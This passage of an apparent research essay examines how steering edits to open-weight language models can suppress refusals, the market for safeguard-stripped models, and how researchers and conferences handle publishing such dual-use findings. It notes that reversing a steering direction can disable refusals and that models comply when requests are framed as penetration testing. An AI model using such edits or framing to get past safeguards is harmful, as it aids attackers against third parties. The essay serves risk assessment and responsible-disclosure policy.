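When *q* is 0.5, accuracy is 0.5 for any *p*. A model that predicts a rise 50% of the time and one that predicts a rise 62% of the time get the same score, although they would make different decisions. More generally, a benchmark counts right answers, so the score barely changes when a shift in a model's inclination gains about as many right answers as it loses. Fafuła found that no version had any real skill. On large companies' stocks, the edited Gemma earned more than the original in rising weeks and lost more in falling ones, so anyone who tested it only in a rising market might have thought the edit improved it.

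The study doesn't show how much of this a more precise method would prevent, because it didn't compare a standard edit with a more precise one. The same person had edited both models, so that person's procedure may have caused some of the side effects. Fafuła also used only one task in one language and had no control with a random edit of similar size. Wollschläger and colleagues did compare standard and more precise edits, and their more careful refusal directions did less damage to truthfulness. Current methods can evidently be improved somewhat, but it isn't clear that someone misusing a model would notice the difference.

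They might notice it on long tasks, where small losses compound. Suppose somebody edits a model to write formally and then has it organise a conference in 30 steps, all of which must succeed. If the edited model completes each step 98% of the time, it completes the whole job with probability

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

A more precise edit that preserved a success rate of 99% per step would give

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

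A difference of one point per step, which most benchmarks couldn't detect, becomes 19 points over the whole task. Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so the true gap would probably be smaller. But tasks of this length are realistic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

### Success against defended models

More precise editing could add more risk for defended models, because the standard edit doesn't always work on them. Some newer edits get past defences that stop the standard one, but they came from research on removing refusals, so it is unknown how much transfer from other research contributes.

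This part of the marginal risk depends on whether developers release defended models, and there is little sign that the most capable models are defended. AISI reports that safeguards hardly impeded its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and that DeepSeek's occasional refusals were inconsistent. CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks, and apparently more so than other Chinese open-weight models. It calls these results a lower bound on misuse, because people who run the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards even if it resists jailbreak prompts. If developers keep improving resistance to jailbreaks without improving tamper resistance, more people who want harmful answers may turn to altered weights.

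### Less skill and effort

Most people who want an altered model don't have to make one. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Other providers sell access. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, reports that one company cut its entry price in October. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, describes a subscription service that the security company Sophos found being offered to hackers. Such services don't always rely on open weights. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reports that one service advertised to criminals was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a closed model.

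Running a capable model is also cheap. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack costs about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An easier method would therefore save effort mainly for the few people who produce altered models, since their customers already do almost no work. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from distributing altered models on a mass scale. If one skilled person makes a more precise edit and uploads the result, everyone who downloads it gets the capability that the edit preserved, without knowing anything about the method. A method that damages the model less could therefore increase the risk even if it is harder to use.

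### What open-weight models can do, and who misuses them

The stakes depend on how capable an altered model could be, and open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models in overall capability, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures and AISI's earlier estimate for cybersecurity are based on different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

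Open-weight models keep gaining abilities even if the lag stays steady. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test. If the lag in cybersecurity stayed at six to seven months, open-weight models would do the same around the middle of 2027. That is a rough extrapolation, and AISI warned in its study that past lags don't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps.

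Criminals already use open-weight models, a trend the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described in November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It also says that the weaknesses attackers are exploiting aren't new, and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

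In an alert from the same month, the FBI reported that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate the copies of one popular framework that attackers control (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The FBI attributes this to the models' capability, their low cost and their "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing", which is the authorised testing of a system's defences.

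Neither account mentions altered models. The FBI's explanation suggests that many attackers don't need them, since the models comply when a request looks like legitimate security work. This fits the results from CAISI and SaferAI. Altered models could still play a part, since investigators who see only an attack may be unable to tell whether someone edited the model. But the official evidence so far concerns the misuse of open-weight models in general, so it doesn't show harm from safeguard removal, let alone from more precise removal.

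### Negligible or cumulative?

The argument that better precision adds negligible risk depends on this high baseline. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies that it is no longer possible to keep AI's offensive capabilities from malicious users. If a standard edit already makes a freely downloadable model answer nearly every harmful request while keeping nearly all of its general knowledge, a slightly cleaner edit changes very little. Anyone trying to reduce the risk would do better to work on what models learn, who can obtain them and how well potential targets defend themselves.

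The opposing argument is that better precision will add more risk as defences and models improve. Better defences would make standard edits less successful, which would increase the advantage of more precise ones. More capable models would also make each percentage point of retained ability more valuable. Suppose a standard edit for formality preserves 96% of the useful letters a model can write, and a more precise edit preserves 99%. The more precise edit adds 3 letters a day for a model that can write 100 useful letters a day, and 300 for a model that can write 10,000.

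The better edit still adds only about 3% in both cases, though. The growth from 100 letters to 10,000 comes from the model, not from the edit. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count the absolute increase in harm or the share of harm that precision causes. The absolute increase matters to potential victims, while the share is a better guide to where prevention would do the most good.

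The first position is better supported for the undefended models people can download today. The second is more plausible for defended models and for long tasks, where the baseline is lower or unmeasured. Official evaluations don't yet settle the question. CAISI didn't test any versions with their built-in safeguards removed, so its report doesn't measure how much capability survives removal or how that depends on the method.

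A direct test would compare four versions of the same model: the original, one with a standard edit, one edited with a method improved for benign purposes, and one with a random edit of the same size as a control. Researchers would measure attack success separately from performance on long, harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for the misuse of concern. They would repeat the comparison on models with tamper-resistance defences and on each new generation of open-weight models. If the improved edit's advantage over the standard one stayed within a few points throughout, better precision would add negligible risk. If the advantage grew with the model's capability or the strength of the defence, small gains would be accumulating.

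Such a test needs to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two success rates near 50%, the number of tasks per version is about

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

This gives roughly 390 tasks for a difference of 10 points and 4,400 for a difference of 3. AISI estimates that a long run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so testing each version would cost about $18,000 or $200,000 respectively, although giving every version the same tasks should reduce the number of tasks needed. Measuring skill and effort requires a separate trial, which would record how long people with different levels of experience take to make a successful edit. They could edit a harmless trait such as formality, so that nobody would have to learn how to remove a refusal.

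## How do authors report offensive results found in benign work?

Researchers who find that steering weakens refusals usually publish the finding and acknowledge that it could help attackers. They differ in how prominently they report it, and few test a defence against it. Surveys of two related fields found similar weaknesses in practice, but neither survey covers steering.

An offensive side-result is a finding useful to attackers that appears in work with another purpose. Five papers from 2026 whose experiments came up earlier contain one. A sixth paper doesn't, but it makes a useful comparison: Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, introduced a steering method and used it to make a model's answers safer. All six deal with refusal or harmful answers, so they aren't a random sample of steering research. Their reporting compares as follows:

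| Paper | Where the offensive result appears | Misuse acknowledged? | Reason for publishing | Code | Defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues | Main text and appendix; abstract mentions the test but not which vector worked best | Yes, in a checklist | None specific to refusal suppression | Promised on acceptance | None against refusal suppression, but the same vector can strengthen refusal |
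| Abdullaev and colleagues (cluster method) | Main text | No | None | Public | None |
| Siu and colleagues | Abstract and main text | Yes | Risk no greater than that of earlier work | Public | None |
| Xiong and colleagues | Abstract and main text | Yes | Weakness exists anyway; disclosure enables defences | Not mentioned in the main text | STEER-BIND, in a preliminary test |
| *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* | Abstract and main text | Yes | Studying the weakness helps to reduce it | Promised | Removing overlap with refusal, which helped partly |
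| Morise | No offensive result, only a warning in the ethics section | Yes | None needed for a protective result | Not mentioned in the main text | Steering towards harmless answers |

Researchers announce releases of code rather than ready-made steering vectors. This makes little practical difference, because people with the code and an open-weight model can compute the vectors themselves.

### Prominence

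The two papers that investigate how steering affects safety report the damage, their main finding, in their abstracts and test a way to reduce it. The two papers that propose better steering methods include refusal suppression as one of several tests, and the result appears further into the paper.

Azizi and colleagues mention a jailbreaking experiment in their abstract, but only as evidence that the sensitive part of a steering vector is noise. The abstract reports that this part is bad for jailbreaking, but not that removing it appeared to make jailbreaking work better. The main text reports that the cleaned vector suppressed refusal best on both models, and an appendix gives the full results.

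Their acknowledgement of misuse has a similar problem. The checklist at the end of the paper lists as a negative impact that the sensitive directions reveal ways to jailbreak a model without an adversarial search. Steering along those directions did make the first word of a refusal less likely, but when the models wrote whole answers, the sensitive part was the least effective vector for suppressing refusal. The checklist refers readers to the section that contains the result for the cleaned vector, but it describes only the risk from the sensitive part.

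Abdullaev and colleagues make refusal suppression the first of three main tests of their cluster method and report results for seven models in two tables. In the abstract, they claim only "more effective behavioral control". They treat a higher attack success rate as better and print the highest in bold, as they would for accuracy. Other papers use the same measure to show how much safety a model has lost. Treating a higher rate as better makes sense when comparing steering methods, but the tables don't include a note that the highest-scoring method is also the most useful to an attacker.

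The benchmark by Siu and colleagues falls in between. Its abstract says that suppressing refusal, which it labels "jailbreaking", often harms a model's moral judgement. Only the main text reports the finding of most interest to an attacker, that conditional steering can suppress refusal just as well with fewer side effects.

Someone who screens papers for misuse by reading titles and abstracts would therefore probably catch the two safety investigations but miss the cluster method, the only one of the three that comes without defences. This doesn't imply that anyone meant to hide a result, because abstracts are short and refusal suppression is a standard way to show that a steering method works.

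### Three justifications

Researchers who defend publication give three main reasons. One, given by Xiong and colleagues, is that "the vulnerability exists regardless of its public disclosure". They accept that malicious people could in theory use their findings to bypass safety filters, but point out that their vectors come from harmless data, so developers may already be offering weakened models without knowing it. This argument is about accidental damage, where the people who most need the information are developers acting in good faith. It would need adjusting to cover a method that makes deliberate refusal suppression more effective, because publishing it would make the improvement available.

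Another reason authors give is that the risk is no greater than that of earlier work. Siu and colleagues call their refusal suppression tests "potentially dangerous" because the edited models may answer harmful queries. They include the tests to measure how robust models are and what else changes when refusal disappears. They argue that the added risk doesn't exceed that of two earlier publications, the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues on the refusal direction and a 2025 paper by Siu and others. This argument about marginal risk uses the published literature as its baseline, including the group's own previous work. Each new paper raises that baseline, so a series of papers could each meet the standard while adding a little more risk.

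The third reason is that disclosure helps people build defences. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the benefits of disclosure outweigh its risks, and cite STEER-BIND as an example of what disclosure makes possible. They also recommend that developers treat a steering vector like a software patch and repeat their safety tests whenever they change the vector or its strength. That advice is useful even if STEER-BIND does not work on other models.

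*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* contains a similar argument. The researchers recognise that someone could use their findings to compromise a model's safety, but consider it crucial to study the problem while steering is becoming popular. They offer an explanation of the damage and a partial remedy, which they acknowledge relies on a simplified picture of refusal. But they foresee no "direct negative applications" of the evaluation framework itself, and promise to release the code to encourage further research.

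Of the three reasons, the first holds only if the weakness already exists, the second only if the paper adds little to what attackers know, and the third only if defenders will use the information. A paper could therefore meet one condition and fail another. For example, a new and much stronger attack might lead to a good defence, but it would clearly add risk beyond that of earlier work.

Content warnings are also common. Azizi and colleagues' paper and the safety audit both open with one, and Morise removes potentially harmful text from an example. These measures protect readers from unpleasant or dangerous model outputs but don't affect what someone could do with the method.

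### What conferences ask for

Conference requirements explain only some of the differences. The benchmark by Siu and colleagues and the cluster method by Abdullaev and colleagues both appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and both papers include an "Impact Statement". Siu and colleagues name the danger in theirs and give a reason for accepting it. Abdullaev and colleagues use a stock sentence, which acknowledges many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". An impact statement therefore doesn't guarantee any discussion of misuse, even when attack success is one of the paper's main results.

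Azizi and colleagues used a more detailed form, the NeurIPS conference's 16-question checklist. One question asks what safeguards apply to the release of models or data with a high risk of misuse. They answered that it didn't apply because they were releasing no new models or scraped datasets. That answer is reasonable given the wording, but the question doesn't cover methods, and the potential for misuse here lies in a method.

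The checklist's question on broader impacts comes closer. Under its guidance, researchers should point out a negative application if there is "a direct path" to it. For example, they should mention that a better image generator could be used to make deepfakes, but they needn't mention that a generic algorithm for training neural networks could speed up the training of a deepfake generator. A steering method is general, like the training algorithm, but its path to misuse can be direct, like the image generator's, because reversing the sign of the edit can be enough to make a method that strengthens refusal suppress it instead.

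### A direction that works both ways

Morise states this problem most plainly, warning in the ethics section that someone can apply a direction that improves safety "with the opposite sign", which may increase unsafe behaviour. The method works with features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations, and its mathematics shows why this is possible.

Morise describes a set of texts by how often each feature is active, then measures how easily one could tell two sets apart from that feature alone. If a feature is active with probability *p* in one set and *q* in the other, the measure is

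j(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in 80% of formal texts and 20% of casual ones. Their average is 0.5, and H(0.5) = 1. H(0.8) and H(0.2) are both about 0.72, so *j* is about 0.28 bits. If the feature were active equally often in both sets, *j* would be zero.

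To steer away from one set, *A*, and towards another, *B*, Morise adds up the measure over all features to get *J*, and looks for a change to the model's text *Y* that raises

J(A, Y) − J(B, Y)

Suppose *A* is casual text, *B* is formal text, and the feature above is the only one. If the feature is active half the time in the model's text, the text is equally far from both sets and the total is zero. If steering raises the feature's activity to 80%, the text matches the formal set and the total is 0.28 − 0 = 0.28. The formula does not depend on which set is desirable. Exchanging the labels *A* and *B* changes the total to −0.28, so the same procedure would favour casual text.

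In the main experiment, the method controlled what kind of question a model asks about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, the best version produced a question about scope 92.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% for an instruction in the prompt. Prompting did as well or better for some other kinds of question. In the safety experiment, Morise steered Llama-3.1-8B towards harmless answers and tested it on jailbreaks. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 5 on eleven aspects of safety, and a version of the method did best overall among the steering methods compared, averaging about 4.8.

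The warning therefore accompanies a protective result. Researchers can acknowledge that an offensive result is possible without having found one, and the same warning would apply to most steering papers. To reduce the risk, Morise recommends standard measures such as safeguards on a system's output, which help only if the operator chooses to use them.

### Research on offensive agents

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) surveys research where the potential for misuse is much more obvious. Its 2026 version covers 54 papers, from 2023 to 2026, that introduce AI agents for breaking into computer systems. The agents are meant for authorised security testing, but anyone who obtains one could use it against someone who hasn't agreed to a test.

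Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through a database search and 19 by following citations of two early papers. They scored each on eleven points, drawn from the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. One of them scored every paper, two language models repeated the scoring as a check, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements. Their main findings include:

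| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Describes how the researchers kept the experiment safe | 91% |
| Contains some discussion of ethics | 68% |
| Recognises dual use | 57% |
| Discusses both benefits and harms | 44% |
| Makes the source code public | 39% |
| Gives defenders any advice | 31% |
| Reports a specific countermeasure | 15% |
| Withholds code or restricts access for security reasons | 7% |

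Happe and Cito conclude that safeguards in this field mostly protect the experiment, not the public. Researchers isolate the agent on a test network or have a person approve its actions. These measures prevent accidents in the laboratory but do nothing once others have the code. Nine papers (17%) bypassed a language model's own safeguards, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's provider.

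The survey's headline result is the gap between 57% and 15%, which depends on a strict definition of a specific countermeasure. A paper had one if it reported a new vulnerability to those responsible, restricted access to its code for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to language models. Eight papers qualified. The survey also counts 13 entries for general advice, such as standard ways to harden a network. Up to four papers could be in both groups, so between 17 and 21 papers (31% to 39%) offered a specific countermeasure, general advice or both. On this looser definition, the ratio falls from about four to one to less than two to one.

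Some gap is also to be expected, because a sentence about misuse takes a minute to write, while a countermeasure can be a research project of its own. It may be more informative that only four papers explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision to go ahead, since that requires thought but no extra experiments.

Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so the figures don't show whether the rules work. The rules vary a lot. USENIX Security requires researchers to list their mitigations or, if they have none, the risks that remain. Two of the other conferences give only a sentence or two of guidance. All six reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply.

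### Research on the security of language models

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) studied research on attacks on language models and defences against them, a field closer to steering. They collected 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024, from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They recorded whether each paper discussed ethics, dual use and misuse, whether its code was public, and whether the researchers had told the affected company before publishing.

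They found that two norms of computer security, minimising harm and disclosing weaknesses responsibly, are not widely adopted in this field. They compare much of the work to "gray hat" hacking, which means breaking into systems without permission but with good intentions. They think the cause is partly cultural, because computer security developed its norms over decades and researchers who come to the subject from language processing may never have encountered them.

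Lent and colleagues classified each paper as an attack, a defence or both from its title and abstract alone, because they wanted to capture how the researchers presented their own work. By that standard, the steering paper on the cluster method would be neither, and the classification would miss the attack results that fill two of its main tables.

The norm of telling the company first also fits steering poorly. It is meant to give a vendor time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but a vendor can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Lent and colleagues consider the norm most clearly relevant to proprietary systems, which a vendor can update.

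### How far the surveys apply to steering

The surveys make it plausible that steering researchers also acknowledge misuse more often than they act on it. The six steering papers fit this pattern, since five acknowledge misuse and two test a defence against the weakness they report. But six papers chosen for their relevance can't establish a rate, and testing a defence is a stricter measure than the one used by Happe and Cito, who counted advice and restricted access as countermeasures.

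The rates may also differ in interpretability research. An agent built to break into computers has obvious potential for misuse, so its developers can hardly avoid the subject. Researchers working on tone or formatting may not think of misuse at all, which would make recognition rarer. But a steering paper usually adds less to what attackers can already do than a working agent does, so the lack of a countermeasure may matter less.

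How the surveys selected papers matters more. Happe and Cito required the offensive agent to be a paper's main contribution, and Lent and colleagues searched for "security" together with terms for types of attack. Both methods would tend to miss offensive side-results, which appear in papers with other purposes. Happe and Cito also mention earlier audits of the broader-impact statements in NeurIPS papers. These audits would be a closer comparison because they cover machine learning in general.

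All such surveys measure what researchers write, which may differ from what they do. Researchers may have warned a developer privately or left out a dangerous detail without saying so in the paper. They could also have written a stock sentence about impact after a long discussion or none.

A survey designed for steering would have to start from every steering paper in a given period, whatever its abstract mentions, and search the main text and appendices for attack success rates. To estimate a share to within *e* with 95% confidence, it would need about

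n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / e²

papers that contain an offensive result. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is about 96. If a quarter of steering papers contained such a result, the researchers would have to read nearly 400 papers to find that many.

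## What should a paper publish, and what should it hold back?

Researchers who improve a steering method should usually publish it and say so if it also suppresses refusals, but leave out details that help only with suppression. Reporting the suppression warns developers and people who build defences, while the omitted details would mainly help someone remove safeguards. This advice assumes that publishing adds little risk, which seems true for today's open-weight models. Publishing a method that defeated an otherwise effective defence would require more caution.

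### Weighing the benefits to attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for judging whether publishing a finding makes its misuse more or less likely. They developed it after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments suited AI.

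"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers two main factors in how much a publication helps attackers. The first is whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. The second is whether they can use it, which depends on whether they will read and understand it, what else they need, and how easily defensive knowledge can be turned into an attack.

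The people who gain most can apply a finding but couldn't have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose a paper describes a better way to make a model write formally. A rough measure of each reader's gain is the chance that they can apply the method, multiplied by the chance that they wouldn't have discovered it. With invented numbers, this gives

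beginner: 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.05

competent programmer: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

leading researcher: 1.00 × 0.30 = 0.30

If the researchers also release code that 60% of beginners can run, the beginner's figure rises to 0.60 while the leading researcher's stays the same. What a paper includes therefore affects who benefits, as well as how much.

The same two factors apply to defenders, along with three others: how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get people to adopt it. Publishing a software flaw is often the better choice because a developer can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Publishing a flaw in locks is harder to justify. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

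Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. This reason applies poorly to steering, which exploits a weakness in the model's weights. But released weights are also hard to fix, because many people own copies and nobody can change them all at once.

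Applied to a steering improvement that also suppresses refusals, the framework gives a mixed result:

| Factor | Steering improvement that also suppresses refusals |
|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | A simpler edit that removes most refusals is already public, but they might not discover the improvement |
| Can they use it? | Yes, if they have some skill, code and open weights; others can download a model that someone else has altered |
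| Does benign knowledge convert into an attack? | Easily, sometimes just by reversing the edit |
| Do defenders already know? | They know that people can remove refusals, but perhaps not that this method does it better |
| Will more people work on a solution? | Probably some, since several groups already study defences |
| Does an effective solution exist? | Often for a model on a provider's servers, but not reliably for open weights |
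| Can the solution spread? | Only to new releases and to operators who choose to adopt it |

The first row matters most today, because an improvement would add little to the simpler edit. The last two rows limit the benefit to defenders, so both effects are probably small. The decision to publish could then depend on benefits unrelated to security, such as better control of tone. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave those benefits out of their framework, which they intend as only one part of the decision.

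The result is different when a benign edit weakens refusals by accident, because publication then helps people who want to prevent the harm and can do so. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework also covers unintended harm, where an important remedy is to fix the technology itself. For example, a company that learns that its JSON vector weakens refusals can replace the vector or stop using it.

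### Giving notice when nobody can issue a patch

Security researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw before they tell the public. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, contrast this practice, called responsible or coordinated disclosure, with full disclosure, or publishing openly to force defenders to act. Under the ethics guidelines in USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), researchers should notify the responsible party as soon as they discover a vulnerability, unless they have convincing reasons to wait. Attackers may find the same flaw independently, and a fix takes time. For widespread flaws, the guidelines suggest reporting through a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

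Coordinated disclosure presumes that somebody can fix the flaw, so it can't protect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Notifying the developer can still help in several ways:

- The developer can test its next model against the method before releasing the weights, while it can still change the model or keep it private.
- Early notice gives the developer more options. Data filtering, for instance, has to happen before training begins.
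- The developer can warn people who customise the current model, and companies that offer it as a service can repeat their safety tests or add filters.

Delaying publication is worthwhile only if someone will use the time. Waiting for a patch to an old model would be pointless, but it might be worth waiting a few weeks for a developer to test a model it is about to release. Even then, the benefit is uncertain because the available defences are weak. A steering method also tends to work on models from several developers, so notifying one of them isn't enough. A coordinator could help notify the others, but it might not treat a steering method as a vulnerability.

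Private notice works least well for accidental damage. The people who most need the warning steer models for their own products. No developer has a complete list of them, so publication is the only practical way to reach them all.

### Rules at the main venues

The main venues ask researchers to consider misuse, but differ in how much they require:

- **NeurIPS.** In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) tells researchers whose work could open security vulnerabilities to recommend or implement protections. Those who expose a vulnerability in a system "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". Penalties for violations can include revoking a paper's publication status.
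- **ICML.** ICML's *Research Ethics* asks for a thoughtful discussion of risks directly associated with a method and strongly encourages mitigation. It makes an allowance for general-purpose methods that people apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". In its 2026 call for papers, ICML permits the stock impact statement that Abdullaev and colleagues used, provided that the consequences are well established.
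- **ICLR.** The International Conference on Learning Representations expects contributors to discuss wider impacts "whenever necessary", according to the code of ethics published by ICLR. For 2027, ICLR recommends an ethics statement but requires a statement about the use of AI.
- **ACL.** The main conferences on language processing use ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which covers deliberate misuse and suggests measures such as restricted release and "providing defenses in addition to attacks". Since 2025, ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) has made the completed checklist public with each accepted paper, starting with the EMNLP conference.
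- **USENIX Security.** The 2026 guidelines are the most demanding. They require an ethics appendix and recognise that the most ethical choice is sometimes "not to publish the research". For 2027, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes the appendix optional, though strongly encouraged. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

These rules are open to interpretation when benign work produces an offensive result. The ICML allowance shouldn't cover refusal suppression that the researchers tested themselves, since a use that appears in their own results is foreseeable. But a stock impact statement can still pass unless a reviewer objects. At NeurIPS, ethics review also happens mainly when someone flags a concern, and NeurIPS (2026) describes the main reviews as the only process for deciding acceptance.

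Reproducibility rules, however, favor disclosure. NeurIPS asks for enough information to reproduce the results, and ACL asks in its checklist for the best settings the researchers found. Leaving out a setting could therefore look like poor science. But researchers can answer "no" on the ACL checklist and explain why, so withholding a setting for security reasons needn't break the rules. ICML now publishes the original submission of every accepted paper alongside the final version, so researchers can't hide a dangerous detail by removing it after review.

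USENIX's policy is the most useful compromise. It lets researchers submit code and data to reviewers in confidence and withhold them from the public if release would create "adversarial risk". Reviewers can then check an attack without the public getting the means to repeat it. This depends on the reviewers keeping the material secret, and other researchers still can't verify the result.

### The debate over interpretability research

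In 2023, AI safety researchers debated whether to publish work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. They worried mainly that understanding models better would help companies build more powerful ones. Removing safeguards is a different danger, but it raises a similar question about whether to publish research that has both protective and harmful uses.

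The post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) gives arguments for and against. Publication brings feedback, attracts researchers and lets them build on one another's work. It can also inspire work with other aims. By then, two papers on improving models' capabilities had cited an interpretability finding from Anthropic as a core motivation. The post recommends circulating the riskiest work among a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. It also warns that a few findings probably account for most of the impact, so a record of harmless publications is weak evidence that a much more important one will be harmless too.

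In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) argued that researchers should keep their work private once it could significantly advance AI capabilities. He proposed a network of people at different organisations who would share findings freely within it and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought the field was not yet close to such findings and acknowledged that secrecy would slow its progress.

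One commenter replied that interpretability consists largely of tools, which improve because many people use them, complain about them and fix them. This commenter would rather have capabilities arrive six months earlier, with everyone able to inspect their models, than have the delay and no such tools. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, another participant argued that most people overestimate the value of publishing compared with sharing work locally. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was surprised by this and thought people in the field published too little for wider audiences. The wider argument about interpretability continued in later posts that link to Soares's post. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, from August 2023, argued that the research could be harmful and that other methods would probably serve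 most of its goals better.

Outside researchers found many of the known side effects of steering because they could test published methods on open models. Sharing those methods only within a closed network would have made such tests harder, and it would offer little protection because anyone can already use the simpler edits.

Nanda and Stephen Casper, another researcher invited to comment, thought that what researchers choose to study often matters more than whether they publish it. Casper suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. That advice suits a project whose only purpose is to remove refusals more effectively, but it is harder to apply to a method for controlling tone, because the researchers may not know that the method suppresses refusals until they test it.

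### Small improvements and silence

The defence that a paper adds no more risk than earlier work can conceal a large change over a series of papers. Suppose an edit for formality spoils 20 letters in every 100, and each of ten papers reduces the number by 10%. The first saves only two letters and each later one saves fewer, but after all ten the number is

20 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 7

Shevlane and Dafoe therefore reject both this defence and the claim that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also recommend judging a line of research by the methods it is likely to lead to. GPT-2's text was hard to direct, so some people argued that the model was of little use for disinformation, but later models began to solve that problem. The USENIX guidelines for 2026 likewise reject the idea that following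 past work is "good enough", since a decision that was once ethical may no longer be.

A researcher can reasonably object to holding back a single paper, because if everyone else publishes, withholding it protects nobody and only deprives defenders of information. But conferences and funders can set rules for many papers at once. A simple first step would be to compare every new method with the same baseline, such as the 2024 edit by Arditi and colleagues, as well as with the latest method. Readers could then see how much a series of papers had added.

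Withholding findings also has drawbacks. If researchers don't report that edits for format or corrigibility weaken refusals, developers will keep using those edits without knowing the risk.

### Options and their costs

Researchers can combine several ways of limiting what a paper gives to attackers:

| Option | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report only aggregate results | Warns readers without giving instructions | Others can't easily check the result |
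| Omit settings | Makes copying slower | Conflicts with reproducibility, and a skilled reader can search for the settings |
| Test a defence alongside | Tells defenders what might work | Takes effort, and a weak test can create false confidence |
| Stage the release | Gives developers time to prepare | Delays benign uses, and someone may replicate the work first |
| Notify developers | Can influence the next release | Doesn't protect existing copies |
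| Leave out the offensive test | Draws no attention to misuse | Leaves the method just as usable for misuse, and defenders less informed |

Staged release works best when a finding is hard to reproduce. After OpenAI held back GPT-2, two master's students built and published their own version to show that partial release was futile. The developers of Grover, a model designed to generate fake news for research, released their code but gave the larger weights only to researchers who asked by email, then made them public several months later. Many steering methods would be much easier to reproduce than either model. Happe and colleagues note that language models can now reconstruct source code from compiled software, so withholding code may also delay others less than it used to.

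Leaving out the offensive test protects little if readers can turn the published method against refusals themselves, though it is the most tempting option because researchers give up nothing by it. The omission also leaves the published evidence on transfer less complete, which makes it harder to judge how careful later papers need to be.

### The curvature study as an example

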